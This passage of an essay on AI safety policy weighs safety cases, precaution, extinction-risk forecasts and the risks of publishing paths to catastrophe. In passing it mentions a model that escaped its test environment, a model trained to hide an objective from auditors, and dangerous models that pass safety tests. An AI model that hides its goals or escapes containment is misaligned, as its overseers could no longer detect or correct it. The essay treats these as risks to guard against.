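A safety case also reduces how much a critic has to explain. The developer claims that the safeguards cover every serious route to harm, so one uncovered route refutes that claim. If the case depends on isolating the model from the internet, a critic can point to a shared service inside the test environment that is still connected. The developer then has to close the connection or show that it doesn't matter, even if the critic hasn't predicted what the model would do once it got out.

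Not every gap should count, however. A critic can always suggest that the model might do something nobody has thought of. If that were enough, no safety case could succeed, and the review would amount to a ban. So somebody still has to decide how plausible a gap must be to count.

### Can anybody write one for advanced AI?

Westover doubts that anyone knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. If no one does, reviewers must either reject every such model or accept weak arguments. Westover expects them to accept weak arguments because the pressure to continue will be strong. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval.

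This has happened in an older industry. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. It also found that people had treated the work as a formality because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than thirty years of flying.

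*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is how to define the system being assessed. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying its conditions of use, and they usually consider its intended use rather than what an adversary could do with it. It is much less clear how to do this for a highly capable AI. If a model writes a program that a customer runs for years, for example, it is unclear whether that program is part of the system. Intended use is also a poor guide to what could go wrong if the model itself might be the adversary. OpenAI also concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

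These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but they don't justify returning the burden of proof to critics. If experts can't yet show that a powerful model is safe, outsiders with less access will find it even harder to show that it is dangerous. A better conclusion is that reviewers should be independent. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the writer of the dissenting report and the people with a veto all work for the company.

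### Opposite catastrophes

Putting the burden on the developer is a form of precaution. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause a permanent catastrophe.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is.
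3. Such a catastrophe would be far worse than the loss or delay of AI's benefits.
4. So governments and companies should take precautions without waiting for proof.

The philosopher Neil Manson raised the main objection in 1999, in a comparison with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they might gain eternal happiness and would lose little. Critics replied that another god might punish exactly those believers. Manson pointed out that precautions have the same problem. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is a reason to stop an activity, the mere possibility that stopping will cause a catastrophe is an equally good reason to continue. Perhaps AI will kill everyone, but perhaps humanity will die in a pandemic that only AI could have prevented. In symbols, the net benefit of precaution is

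(p − q) × L

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, q is its probability with the precaution, and L is the loss. If we know nothing about either path, we have no reason to think p is larger than q, and the argument for precaution fails however large L is.

A mechanism can break the tie if it makes catastrophe more likely without the precaution than with it, even if catastrophe remains unlikely. But this creates a new difficulty, because when L is enormous, even a tiny and badly supported difference between p and q would outweigh every ordinary concern.

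The usual fix is to consider only realistic possibilities. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. He added that the threats must be realistic.

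The condition about gains is hard to satisfy for a permanent ban on advanced AI, because someone with an incurable disease may care a lot about what AI could do for medicine. It is easier to satisfy for a pause of a few months, which would only delay most of the benefits.

### How much path a realistic possibility needs

Gardiner didn't define "realistic" precisely. One reasonable test requires a known mechanism for each step that the routes share, no known barrier that would reliably stop them, and some steps that people have already observed. This is much less than a full path. Loss of control arguably passes, because training can produce goals that developers didn't intend and a model has already escaped from its test environment. The claim that a future AI will destroy humanity in revenge for a delay doesn't pass, because nobody has explained why an AI would want that.

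Strong evidence can also rule out a possibility without anyone examining each route to it. Before CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and that the Earth and much denser stars had survived. This meant they didn't have to refute every story about how a collider might destroy the planet. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so skeptics about AI have to examine the mechanisms.

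Some opposite catastrophes pass the test too. Westover accepts that a long pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first and destroy its rivals. That danger has a mechanism, and it doesn't cancel out the danger of going too fast. Westover argues that the United States is several months ahead of China and that the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. On that view, American companies could pause briefly without losing the lead, but a pause of several years would require an agreement with China. We learn more by comparing two realistic dangers in this way than by listing every catastrophe we can imagine.

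### Unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to reach such an estimate. Insurers count past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have a well-tested physical theory, but there is no such theory for AI. The remaining way is to rely on forecasters' judgment.

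Good forecasters have proved their skill on more ordinary questions, but this is little evidence of their skill at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. That outcome had a 37% chance if the first forecaster was right and a 99% chance if the second was. It therefore favors the second forecaster by less than three to one, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

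They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. They argue that a government needs a better reason than such estimates to impose costly restrictions on people who reasonably disagree. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers can't support precise calculations. But a government that declines to act is also making a judgment about the risk, and people who would bear the harm can reasonably disagree with that too. Rough estimates can still help if the decision doesn't depend on their exact value. Suppose a precaution would be justified if it removed a risk of 0.1%. The experts and the superforecasters would then both favor it, even though their estimates differ eightfold. Narayanan and Kapoor could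 reply that both estimates may be too high, and nobody can prove otherwise.

Governments also put the burden of proof on companies without calculating the probability of disaster. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and officials don't first estimate how many people it would kill. A rule requiring AI developers to supply a safety case could rest on the same principle. Officials would still need a rough idea of what could go wrong to decide how strict to make the rule.

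### What would count against the argument

An argument compatible with every route to catastrophe is hard to refute, because if a critic rules out one route, defenders can point to another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this complaint in the title of their essay on "unfalsifiable" stories. People who make structural arguments can answer it by naming observations that would lower their estimates of the risk.

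Repeated success at finding hidden goals would be one reason to worry less that AI systems will hide dangerous ones. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. If teams kept succeeding with far more capable models, and without special access to the training data, hidden goals would look much less dangerous. The claim that people will lose influence once institutions no longer need them would be weaker if a country automated most of its work and, ten years later, its citizens were still removing governments and winning higher incomes.

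Good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe, though some people say it proves nothing because a dangerous model would behave well too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a dangerous model would pass a test 80% of the time and a safe one 98% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 45%, and if it fails, the chance rises to 91%. Anyone who treats failures as alarming therefore has to treat passes as at least slightly reassuring.

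Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we can learn much about a system strong enough to defeat humanity by testing weaker ones. They may be right, but then alarming behavior in weaker systems should also give us less evidence about the stronger one.

Developers should accept the same discipline. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. People who warn of catastrophe could publish a similar list for their own arguments.

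### The danger of publishing a path

People who have worked out a detailed path to catastrophe may have a good reason not to publish it, because it could help someone carry it out. In 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. Those public warnings had this effect without explaining how to make the weapons.

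Researchers can often show that a dangerous step is possible without publishing the details. In 2022, scientists at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed the purpose of an AI program designed to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists published the result as a warning, but left out the new structures and any instructions for making the molecules.

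The risk of publishing a path depends on what it describes. A detailed account of a biological attack could help an attacker, but an account of how citizens might gradually lose influence would not give anyone a weapon. An account of how an AI might escape falls in between. It could help engineers fix a security flaw, but it could also help someone who wanted to set a model loose, and future models may learn from it if it ends up in their training data.

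Secrecy makes weak arguments harder to detect, so "we can't tell you" shouldn't settle a dispute. A developer or researcher can publish the mechanism, give the sensitive steps to independent reviewers with the right expertise, and let them report whether each step is sound. OpenAI already allows its public reports to be redacted and outside experts to test its models and safeguards. Critics would still not see the whole path, but they would know that someone without a stake in the answer had checked it.
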